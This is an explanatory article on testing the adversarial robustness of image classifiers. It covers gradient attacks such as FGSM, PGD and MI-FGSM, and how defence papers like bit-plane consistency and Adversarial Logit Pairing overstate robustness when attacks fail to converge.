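# Testing adversarial robustness with stronger white-box attacks and the MI-FGSM transfer attack: what the results show

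## Adversarial examples, threat models and gradient attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, an image classifier that labels a photograph correctly may give it a different label, with high confidence, after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences, but most failed soon after publication, when others tested them with stronger attacks.

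Papers that propose a defence often test it with attacks that use the defended model's own gradients, strengthened by running more iterations or by targeting chosen wrong labels. They then test it on adversarial examples made on a different model, commonly with MI-FGSM, a gradient attack that steps along a running sum of past gradients. Judging these results requires some definitions and an understanding of the simpler attacks that the stronger ones extend.

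Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition. A classifier assigns a score $g_k(x)$ to each class $k$ and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose it labels the image $x$ correctly as class $c$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d.$$

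The last condition keeps $z$ a valid image, with all $d$ of its pixel values between 0 and 1. The perturbation budget is $\varepsilon$. The distance $d(x,z)$ is usually the L∞ norm, the largest change to any one pixel value, so the attacker may alter every value at once as long as none changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers write budgets as fractions of 255. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, the common budget is 8/255, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used budgets up to 16/255, because changes of that size look like slight noise, if they are visible at all, and still cause many misclassifications. The *RobustBench* leaderboard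 (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) keeps 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but allows only 4/255 on ImageNet, so ImageNet percentages from different papers may not be comparable.

The perturbation budget must be small for the definition to make sense. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker allowed to change every pixel value by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey. No classifier could reasonably be expected to label that image correctly.

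### Threat models

A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts it as part of the defence, because a claim of robustness without a threat model is often either impossible to refute or trivially false.

The attacker's goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In some applications, only one kind of error matters. In malware detection, for example, the attacker benefits only when a malicious program is classified as harmless. The attacker's knowledge can range from all of the model's parameters to only the predicted label. The attacker's capabilities are the changes they are allowed to make to the input, which for image classifiers are usually limited by the L∞ budget.

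That budget represents real attackers poorly, since they don't have to keep every pixel change within 8/255. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the budget because it gives a precise claim that others can test, and because a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Robustness to these small changes does not show that a model would withstand realistic attacks.

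The convention in the field is that a defence must hold against an attacker who knows how it works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The reason is that designs leak and are hard to replace. Carlini and colleagues allow small secrets, similar to an encryption key, if the defender can easily change them and the attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

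### True robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and a classifier that returns the label $f(x)$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\right],$$

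where $x_i+\delta$ must again be a valid image and the bracket counts 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum makes this a worst case. A single bad point anywhere in the permitted region costs the model the whole image.

Sampling estimates an average well but a minimum very badly, and there are too many cases to check them all. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, each can take 17 whole-number settings (fewer near black or white), so there are about $10^{3780}$ permitted pictures around one original.

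Cleverer exact methods exist, but their running times still explode in the worst case. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced one of them, reports that verifying even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm avoids this. The difficulty comes from the ReLU, a unit that passes positive inputs on and turns negative ones into zero. A verifier must consider two cases for each ReLU whose input can change sign within the permitted region, and the cases multiply. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) reduced the number of cases by first proving that most units in their networks never change sign within the region. This let them compute the first exact adversarial error rate for a classifier of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At a budget of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, they found an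 adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for the rest.

Nine years later, exact verification can do more but is still limited. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of convolutional networks trained to make their robustness easier to prove. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each CIFAR-10 test image. For one network at a perturbation budget of 2/255, it proved 66.04% of the images robust and ran out of time on 6.58%, so the true robust accuracy is between 66% and about 73%. A wider version of the network left 14.33% undecided. At 8/255 the timeouts fell to just over 1%, but the networks tested at that budget classify only about 57% of unaltered images correctly, and the verifier could certify about 35%. The competition's benchmark for vision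 transformers, a newer architecture, uses models of two and three layers and a budget of 1/255.

For most defended models, nobody can compute the exact robust accuracy, so researchers search for adversarial examples instead. Finding one proves that the model isn't robust on that image, but one may still exist if the search fails.

### The loss and its gradient

A search needs something to climb. The class label is no use for this, because it stays constant until it suddenly flips, and attacks therefore work on a smooth quantity that rises as the classifier becomes less sure of the right answer. A network's last layer produces one raw score $z_k$ per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The cross-entropy loss for an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives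 to that label:

$$L(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The loss is near zero when the model is confident and right, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower this loss, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all pixels.

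### FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right).$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. This is the best choice under the L∞ limit if we treat the loss as linear near $x$. A perturbation $\delta$ then raises the loss by the sum of the products $\delta_i \cdot (\nabla_x L)_i$, which is largest when every $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as its gradient entry. If a linear score has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, the attack shifts it by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels while the budget stays the same. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst permitted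 input exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Deep networks bend, and a direction that is right at $x$ may be wrong a little further on. Kurakin and colleagues therefore repeated the step with a small size $\alpha$ and measured the gradient anew each time. This is I-FGSM, also known as the basic iterative method or BIM:

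$$x^{0} = x, \qquad x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\right)\right\}.$$

Clipping returns any pixel value that differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$ to that limit, and any value outside the range from black to white to the nearest end of that range. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by 1 per step on a 0 to 255 scale, and took 20 steps when $\varepsilon$ was 16.

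Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, applies the same update from a different starting point. It first jumps to a random place in the permitted region:

$$x^{0} = x + u,\quad u_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon], \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\right)\right).$$

Here $\Pi$ projects the input back into the permitted region. Under the L∞ limit, this projection is the same clipping as before. Carlini and colleagues call I-FGSM and PGD nearly identical apart from the random start, and advise against counting them as separate tests.

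A made-up classifier with three grey pixels and two classes, A and B, shows the mechanics. Let its logits differ by

$$z_A - z_B = -0.02\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2 + 0.01\,x_3 - 0.23,$$

with pixel values from 0 to 255. The image (120, 60, 3) belongs to class A, and the classifier agrees, with a probability of 0.599. The gradient of the loss there is (0.0080, −0.0201, −0.0040), and its signs are (+, −, −). With a budget of 8, FGSM moves to (128, 52, −5), and clipping raises the impossible −5 to 0. I-FGSM with a step of 2 gets to the same place more slowly:

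| Point | Pixel values | $z_A - z_B$ | Probability of A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | (120, 60, 3) | 0.40 | 0.599 | 0.513 |
| I-FGSM, step 1 | (122, 58, 1) | 0.24 | 0.560 | 0.580 |
| I-FGSM, step 2 | (124, 56, 0) | 0.09 | 0.522 | 0.649 |
| I-FGSM, step 3 | (126, 54, 0) | −0.05 | 0.488 | 0.718 |
| I-FGSM, step 4, and FGSM | (128, 52, 0) | −0.19 | 0.453 | 0.793 |

The label changes to B at the third small step. A fifth step would give (130, 50, 0), which clipping would return to (128, 52, 0). PGD from a random start at (113, 66, 9), for example, takes eight steps of size 2 to reach that corner. All three attacks reach the same corner because this classifier is linear, so the signs of its gradient are the same everywhere.

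FGSM and PGD reduce a real network's accuracy by different amounts. Mądry and colleagues attacked one of their CIFAR-10 models with a perturbation limit of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

That model was a product of adversarial training, the method behind most of the defences that matter here. Its parameters $\theta$ solve, approximately, a minimisation over a maximisation:

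$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

In practice, an attack performs the inner maximisation. At each training step, PGD turns the current batch of images into adversarial examples, and the optimiser then updates the parameters to lower the loss on those examples. The choice of inner attack matters a lot. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget withstood FGSM but had no robustness against PGD.

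### What the attacker can see

FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD all need a model's gradient to increase its loss. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the defended model's parameters and can compute this gradient directly. A black-box attack does not use the defended model's parameters or gradients, and there are two main ways to carry one out.

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a gradient attack on another network, the source model, and submits the resulting examples to the defended network. The attack relies on different networks often misclassifying the same adversarial examples. How often they do so depends heavily on the source model. With seven-step PGD, examples made on the CIFAR-10 model itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Examples made on an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, and those made on a copy without adversarial training reduced it to 86.0%, barely below its accuracy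 on unaltered images.

The other approach is to query the defended model and use its outputs. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the probabilities change, as the ZOO attack does. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move along the boundary of the wrong class towards the original image. The Boundary Attack does this. According to Carlini and colleagues, the changes it needs are often about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but it takes many more queries to find them.

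If a model has no adversarial examples within the budget, no attacker can find one, however much they know about the model. Robustness against white-box attackers therefore implies robustness against black-box ones. A failed white-box attack is weaker evidence, because the model may have gradient masking, which makes its gradients useless to the attack without removing any adversarial examples. An attacker with a different loss function, a source model or enough queries may still find them.

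## What the attack suite measures and what is inferred from it

Two defence papers from 2020 combine strengthened white-box attacks with MI-FGSM transfer attacks. Both report results for CIFAR-10 classifiers with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and both conclude that their models are really robust and not just hard to attack.

### Two evaluations

Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, proposed a defence that needs no adversarial examples during training. In binary, each colour value has eight digits, and the lowest ones carry only fine detail. The method makes a coarse copy $q(x)$ of each training image $x$ by adding a little random noise and rounding away the lowest five digits. A value of 100, for instance, becomes 112 three times in four and 80 otherwise. The training loss then penalises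 any difference between the logits $g$ for the image and for its copy:

$$L(x,y) + \lambda\,\|g(x)-g(q(x))\|_2^2.$$

Small adversarial changes mostly affect the low digits, so a network that gives them little weight should be harder to fool. The method is also faster than adversarial training with PGD, taking 69 seconds for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images compared with 258.

Addepalli and colleagues attacked the resulting network, a ResNet-18, with up to 1,000 steps of PGD. For the transfer attacks, they ran seven steps of PGD or MI-FGSM on two source models, another ResNet-18 and a VGG19. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network still classified correctly. The "Bit-plane" column shows the new defence, and the other columns show networks trained for comparison.

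| Attack | Bit-plane | PGD training | FGSM training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 82.7 | 92.9 | 92.3 |
| White-box FGSM | 50.1 | 54.6 | 96.9 | 16.0 |
| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 41.7 | 50.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 35.7 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| White-box PGD, 1,000 steps | 34.4 | 47.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD transfer from VGG19 | 80.4 | 81.4 | 85.9 | 16.9 |
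| PGD transfer from ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 81.2 | 85.6 | 0.0 |
| MI-FGSM transfer from VGG19 | 79.0 | 80.5 | 76.4 | 13.0 |
| MI-FGSM transfer from ResNet-18 | 79.0 | 80.6 | 74.2 | 0.0 |

Addepalli and colleagues also ran 1,000-step PGD attacks that targeted specific wrong labels. The bit-plane network kept 65.2% accuracy when the target was the label it considered least likely, and 63.1% when the target was random. On a sample of 1,000 images, repeating a 50-step attack from 1,000 random starting points lowered accuracy only from 35.6% to 34.9%. Because this drop was small and the white-box attacks lowered accuracy more than the black-box ones, they concluded that gradient masking does not explain the network's robustness.

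Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, changed adversarial training itself. In place of one bad perturbation per image, their version learns a whole probability distribution $p$ of bad perturbations $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{p}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)\big] + \lambda H(p)\Big\}.$$

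The entropy term $H(p)$ favours spread-out distributions. Without it, the optimal distribution would put all the probability on the single worst perturbation, and the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial training.

The most robust version kept 52.18% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, 51.69% under 100 steps, and 53.27% under white-box MI-FGSM. Dong and colleagues added PGD with a different loss function, which left 52.49%, and an attack on the network's internal features, which left 52.38%. They also ran transfer attacks with PGD and MI-FGSM, as well as SPSA, a query attack that estimates the gradient from many random nearby points. All of these fooled their models less often than the white-box attacks did. Dong and colleagues concluded that their method improves robustness and does not cause gradient masking. But SPSA was still getting stronger at the largest number of points they tested.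 Accuracy fell by roughly two percentage points with each doubling, from 62.2% with 256 points per estimate to 56.3% with 2,048.

Results like these are used as evidence for four claims: that the model has a certain accuracy under these attacks, that this accuracy is close to its true robust accuracy, that its gradients are not masked, and that it is more robust than another defence. The tables directly establish only the first. For example, the bit-plane network kept 34.4% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD, which anyone with the network and the attack settings can check.

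### Why failed attacks give only an upper bound

True robust accuracy covers every permitted perturbation, but an attack tries only some of them. Let $S$ be the set of permitted perturbations and $T_i$ the ones that the attacks actually tried on image $x_i$. A minimum over part of a set cannot be lower than the minimum over the whole set, so

$$\min_{\delta\in T_i}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]\ \ge\ \min_{\delta\in S}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right].$$

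Averaged over the test images, the left side is the measured robust accuracy and the right side is the true robust accuracy. The gap between them is the share of images that have an adversarial example no attack found. This share cannot be determined from the measurement, because a robust image and an image whose adversarial example the attacks missed give the same result.

An upper bound on robust accuracy can be valid but too loose to be useful. The FGSM-trained network in the table kept 85.9% accuracy under PGD transfer from VGG19 and 76.4% under MI-FGSM transfer. Both figures are valid upper bounds, but its true robust accuracy is 0.0%, since white-box PGD reduced its accuracy to that level. A measured accuracy of zero is exact whatever the attack, because the true value cannot be lower.

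Attacks also miss adversarial examples on undefended networks. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) traces such failures to losses so close to zero that rounding errors make the gradient inaccurate, to units that switch on or off as the image changes, and to too few iterations. One undefended CIFAR-10 network had 6.26% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, which fell to 0.10% when the loss targeted the second most likely label.

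The gap can be much larger for defended networks. Croce and Hein re-tested JEM-10, a defence with random elements, using AutoAttack, their fixed set of four attacks. The paper that proposed JEM-10 had reported 47.6% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack reduced this to 9.92%. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with a variant of FGSM kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, which is also an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

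### Scoring each image against every attack

An attacker who fails with one method can try another, so a test with several attacks should count an image as correct only if it survives all of them. Suppose that attack A leaves 60 of 100 images correct and attack B leaves 62:

| | B fails | B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A succeeds | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

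Only 45 images survive both attacks, so measured robust accuracy is 45%, lower than the 60% under attack A alone or the 62% under attack B alone. It can't be calculated from those two separate results, which are compatible with any figure from 22% (no image fooled by both attacks) to 60% (every image fooled by B also fooled by A).

For a set of attacks $\mathbf{A}$, where $a(x_i)$ is the image that attack $a$ makes from $x_i$, the formula is

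$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a\in\mathbf{A}}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\right].$$

Dong and colleagues counted an image as robust only if their model classified it correctly under every white-box attack. The strongest single attack left their best model at 51.69% accuracy, and all the attacks together left it at 50.56%. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022) explains that AutoAttack uses the same rule. Carlini and colleagues note that the difference is often this small, but they recommend the combined figure because it is a tighter bound and allows a fair comparison between defences tested with several attacks. Addepalli and colleagues scored their random restarts per image but listed different kinds of attack separately. Their table therefore shows that the combined accuracy is at most 34.4%, but not whether the targeted or transfer attacks fooled any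 images that untargeted PGD missed.

### Sampling error

The upper bound holds for the images in the test. If the result is meant to describe new images of the same kind, it also has a sampling error. With $n$ randomly chosen images and a measured share $p$, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 50% accuracy, the margin of sampling error is 3.1 percentage points either way for 1,000 images and about 1 point for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Researchers often use the smaller sample for attacks that need a lot of computation, such as the one Addepalli and colleagues ran with 1,000 restarts. Accuracy in that test fell from 35.6% to 34.9%, so the extra restarts fooled seven more images. Sampling error cannot have produced the drop because the images were the same throughout, although another 1,000 images might have given a somewhat different drop.

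A larger sample reduces this margin but does not correct for adversarial examples that the attack missed. Testing JEM-10 on a million images with the original attacks would have given a very precise estimate of its accuracy against those attacks, but would still have overstated its robustness.

### Comparing two defences

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, because the attacks can miss adversarial examples. If one defence keeps 50% accuracy and another 45% under the same attacks, the second could still be more robust, since the attacks may have missed more adversarial examples on the first.

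This happened with feature scattering, an earlier defence in Dong and colleagues' comparison. It kept 70.85% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, while ordinary PGD adversarial training kept 50.03%. Under all the white-box attacks combined, feature scattering kept only 37.40% and PGD adversarial training kept 48.26%. The attack on internal features caused nearly all of this change. Without it, feature scattering would have appeared much more robust than PGD adversarial training.

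Addepalli and colleagues found a similar case among variants of their own method. One variant measured the difference between logits by summing absolute differences instead of squared differences. The resulting network had 92.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 35.9% under 1,000 steps of PGD, both higher than for the network they proposed. But 100 random restarts of a 500-step attack cut its accuracy from 37.5% to 24.8%, so they attributed its apparent robustness to gradient masking.

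Training settings can decide a comparison even if the attacks are equally good on both models. The best model of Dong and colleagues beat the one they trained with PGD adversarial training by 2.3 points on the combined score, more than the sampling error. But their PGD model also scored 3.4 points above the older one released by Mądry and colleagues, which used the same method and architecture. When Dong and colleagues used a larger network and better training settings from another paper for both methods, the lead under 100-step PGD shrank to 0.8 points (55.01% against 54.20%). Their method may well be better, but an advantage this small could depend on the training run. Repeating the training several times and reporting the spread would help to show whether it does.

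### The argument in premises

The step from measured robust accuracy to true robust accuracy needs five premises:

1. The attacks were run on the full defence and stayed within its threat model.
2. The attacks converged, so more steps or restarts would not find more adversarial examples.
3. The loss they used can lead to any wrong label that is reachable within the budget.
4. The gradients they used were informative.
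5. No attack built for this defence would do better.

If all five hold, measured robust accuracy should be close to true robust accuracy. If one fails, the defence may still be robust, but the test no longer gives good reason to think so.

The white-box part of the suite supports premise 1, provided that the attack has access to every component of the defence. Both papers' defences are easy to test because the bit-plane rounding and the learned distributions are used only during training, which leaves an ordinary network to attack. A defence that processes each image before classifying it is harder to test, because an attack may leave out that processing or fail to compute a gradient through it. The accuracy figures won't show such a mistake, so readers have to check the code or the description of the attack.

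If accuracy stops falling as the attack runs for more iterations, that supports premise 2. The bit-plane network's accuracy fell 6.0 points between 7 and 20 steps but only 1.3 more between 20 and 1,000. Random restarts check whether the attack would have done better from another starting point. However, an attack also stops improving when the gradient is zero, so a plateau in accuracy does not establish premise 4.

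Targeted attacks are relevant to premise 3 because the usual untargeted loss pushes the correct label down without choosing a wrong one to push up, and it can miss a label that a targeted attack would reach. Trying one target per image is a weak test of this, since CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels for every image. The targeted attacks of Addepalli and colleagues tried either the least likely label or a random one. The accuracies under these attacks, 65.2% and 63.1%, mainly show that forcing one particular mistake is harder than causing any mistake.

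The MI-FGSM transfer attack is used to test premise 4. It doesn't use the defended model's gradients, so masking them can't misdirect it. If it succeeds on images where the white-box attack failed, something is wrong with the white-box attack. The FGSM-trained network shows this kind of warning sign. Its accuracy was 96.9% under white-box FGSM, higher than on unaltered images, but 78.7% on FGSM examples made on VGG19. For the bit-plane network, the transfer attacks were far weaker than white-box PGD, as we would expect if its gradients were informative. But we would see the same result if the gradients were partly masked and the examples transferred poorly, so the support for premise 4 is limited.

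Nothing in the suite supports premise 5. PGD and MI-FGSM existed before the defences they are used to test, and adding iterations, changing target labels or switching the source model does not adapt them to a new design. Carlini and colleagues warn that standard attacks and their default settings have been tuned only against existing defences and may work badly on a new one. The argument also depends mostly on premise 5, because if no attack at all could do better, the suite would miss no adversarial examples and measured robust accuracy would equal true robust accuracy.

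Addepalli and colleagues also tried attacks outside the suite that used their own training penalty. With 50 steps each, the strongest of these reduced accuracy to 34.41% and standard PGD reduced it to 34.68%. This is some evidence for premise 5, but all of these attacks were variants of PGD with a different loss, so a different kind of attack might still succeed.

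## More iterations and the convergence of the attack

Defence papers usually support premise 2, that the attacks converged, by running PGD for 100 or 1,000 steps and showing that accuracy hardly changes. The strength of this evidence depends on the step size, the starting points and the shape of the loss inside the permitted region.

### Steps, step size and starting points

Each PGD step moves a pixel value by $\alpha$, so $K$ steps move it by at most $K\alpha$. An attack that starts from the original image can use its whole budget $\varepsilon$ only if $K\alpha$ is at least $\varepsilon$. With a random start, a pixel may begin at one end of its permitted range while the adversarial examples lie at the other, $2\varepsilon$ away. At a budget of 8/255, covering that distance takes 8 steps of 2/255 or 160 steps of 0.1/255. Carlini and colleagues give a similar rule of thumb, in which the number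 of iterations needed is proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size.

If the steps are too short, PGD can be weaker than FGSM, which uses the whole budget in one step. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this for cybersecurity classifiers, which work on tables of numbers instead of images. PGD did less damage than FGSM with a step size of 0.01, and overtook it only when the step size reached 0.05. The paper attributes this to the scaling of its data, but ten steps of 0.01 cover a distance of at most 0.1 on any data, which is short of the 0.3 budget.

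One common setting is $\alpha = 2.5\,\varepsilon/K$, which lets the attack move slightly farther than the width of the region. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses it to test ImageNet classifiers, with ten steps and one random start. Under this rule, adding steps also makes each step smaller, so comparing 10 steps with 100 changes both the number of steps and their size. Keeping $\alpha$ fixed while adding steps is a different test, so a paper should state which test it uses.

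Even an attack that can reach every corner of the region may end up at the wrong one. For example, a made-up model has two classes and takes a single pixel value, which the attacker may change by up to 8. The loss is 1.2 at a change of −8, 0.2 at −3, 0.6 at +2 and 0.1 at +8, and it changes linearly between these points. The model makes a mistake when the loss exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, because the correct class then has a probability below one half. Every change below about −5.5 is therefore adversarial.

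From any start above −3, PGD with a step size of 1 climbs towards the peak at +2 and then hops back and forth across it. The loss never exceeds 0.6, however many steps the attack takes. From a start below −3, the attack climbs to −8 and succeeds. About 31% of random starts lie there, so one start will probably fail, but ten will succeed almost 98% of the time. In general, if a single start succeeds with probability $p$, then $r$ independent starts succeed with probability

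$$1-(1-p)^r.$$

Carlini and colleagues report that using at least 10 random starts has worked well in earlier research. Ten starts are plenty for the made-up model. But if only one start in 1,000 leads to an adversarial example, an attack with ten starts has a 1% chance of finding one, while an attack with 10,000 starts will almost certainly succeed.

A larger step size can also help. With a step size of 6, an attack that starts at +2.5 jumps over the dip to −3.5 and then reaches −8. But from +1, the same attack alternates between +1 and +7 forever. No step size is best for every image and model, so Carlini and colleagues recommend trying several, and some later attacks adjust the step size automatically.

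### How many steps an attacker can afford

A threat model limits how much the attacker may change the image, but it should rarely limit their computation, because a white-box attacker has a copy of the network and can run it on their own hardware. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 takes ten times as much computation, which is still very little for a single image.

Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, wrote that no reasonable threat model allows 10 or 100 iterations but not 1,000, and suggested 1,000 as a safe starting point. In a later paper that replaced this advice, Carlini and colleagues made the weaker claim that few reasonable threat models set such a limit. Such limits make more sense for black-box attackers, who must query someone else's system and may have to pay for each query or risk detection.

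Running 1,000 steps is usually practical for people testing a defence, too. In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, for example, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes through the 50,000 training images, using seven-step PGD. Each pass needs eight gradients per image, seven for the attack and one to update the network, so training a network takes about 80 million gradient computations. A 1,000-step attack on all 10,000 test images takes 10 million, an eighth as many, though random restarts multiply that number.

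### The doubling test

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the attack had not converged. They also suggest plotting the attack's success against the number of iterations for at least a few inputs, and the curve should eventually level off.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, white-box attacks reportedly generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations if each step changes pixel values by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. However, one attack reportedly needed a million iterations.

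The bit-plane network nearly passes the doubling test. It loses 1.3 points between 20 and 1,000 steps, or about a quarter of a point each time the number of steps doubles.

The plot is easier to judge with the iterations on a logarithmic scale. Suppose an attack fools another 1% of the images each time the number of steps doubles. On a linear scale, the curve looks steep between 10 and 20 steps and almost flat between 500 and 1,000, although accuracy falls by the same amount in both intervals.

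A plot of the loss for a single image should rise at most steps. If it keeps jumping up and down, a smaller step size may help. But neither plot can reveal an adversarial example on the far side of a dip in the loss. In the made-up model, an attack that starts at +1 with a step size of 1 passes the doubling test at any number of iterations.

### Adversarial Logit Pairing

The best-known defence to fail against more iterations is Adversarial Logit Pairing (ALP), which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed for ImageNet. It adds a penalty to adversarial training. For a batch of $m$ images $x_i$ with adversarial versions $\tilde{x}_i$, the training loss is

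$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(g(x_i),\,g(\tilde{x}_i)\big),$$

where $J$ is the usual loss of adversarial training, $g$ gives the logits and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The bit-plane defence uses a similar penalty, but with a coarse copy of the image in place of the adversarial version. Kannan and colleagues argued that ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give both versions the same label but never indicates that they show the same picture.

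Adversarial training on ImageNet took about six days on 53 graphics processors, and the computation required grows with the number of attack steps. Kannan and colleagues also used short attacks in testing, with at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each at a budget of 16/255. These attacks can move a pixel value by at most 20/255, which is enough to reach the limit from the original image but not to cross the whole permitted range of 32/255. All the attacks were targeted, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the label from one dog breed to a similar one.

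Under the strongest of these white-box attacks, ALP kept 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty. Kannan and colleagues described this as the state of the art, but cautioned that others might develop attacks against their method and that they had no proof its true robustness was similar to what they measured.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the code and an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. The evaluation code ran 20 steps of PGD by default, and raising this to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. With random target labels and the same budget of 16/255, the model classified 0.6% of the images correctly and gave the target label for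 98.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

Plots of the loss around individual images help explain why short attacks had failed. Near some images, the ALP network's loss was lower and bumpier than that of a network with ordinary training. ALP therefore made PGD take more steps to find adversarial examples but did not remove them, and at 16/255 both networks ended up at roughly 0% accuracy.

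Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result in private correspondence but replied that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating. The 27.9% figure was for an Inception network, while the released model was a residual network. The released model was also trained on clean images with the pairing penalty, although the paper mainly recommended combining ALP with training on adversarial examples.

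The 0.6% therefore measures the robustness of the released model, not the unreleased ones. But it still casts doubt on the 27.9%, because that figure depended on attacks of ten steps or fewer. Carlini and colleagues, including Kurakin, Goodfellow and Athalye, later advised researchers to release the same models they had evaluated.

### Logit squeezing and distorted loss surfaces

Kannan and colleagues also proposed two methods that need less computation and use no adversarial examples during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen training images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both methods add random noise to the training images. Logit squeezing seemed surprisingly good on MNIST, where they reported 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training.

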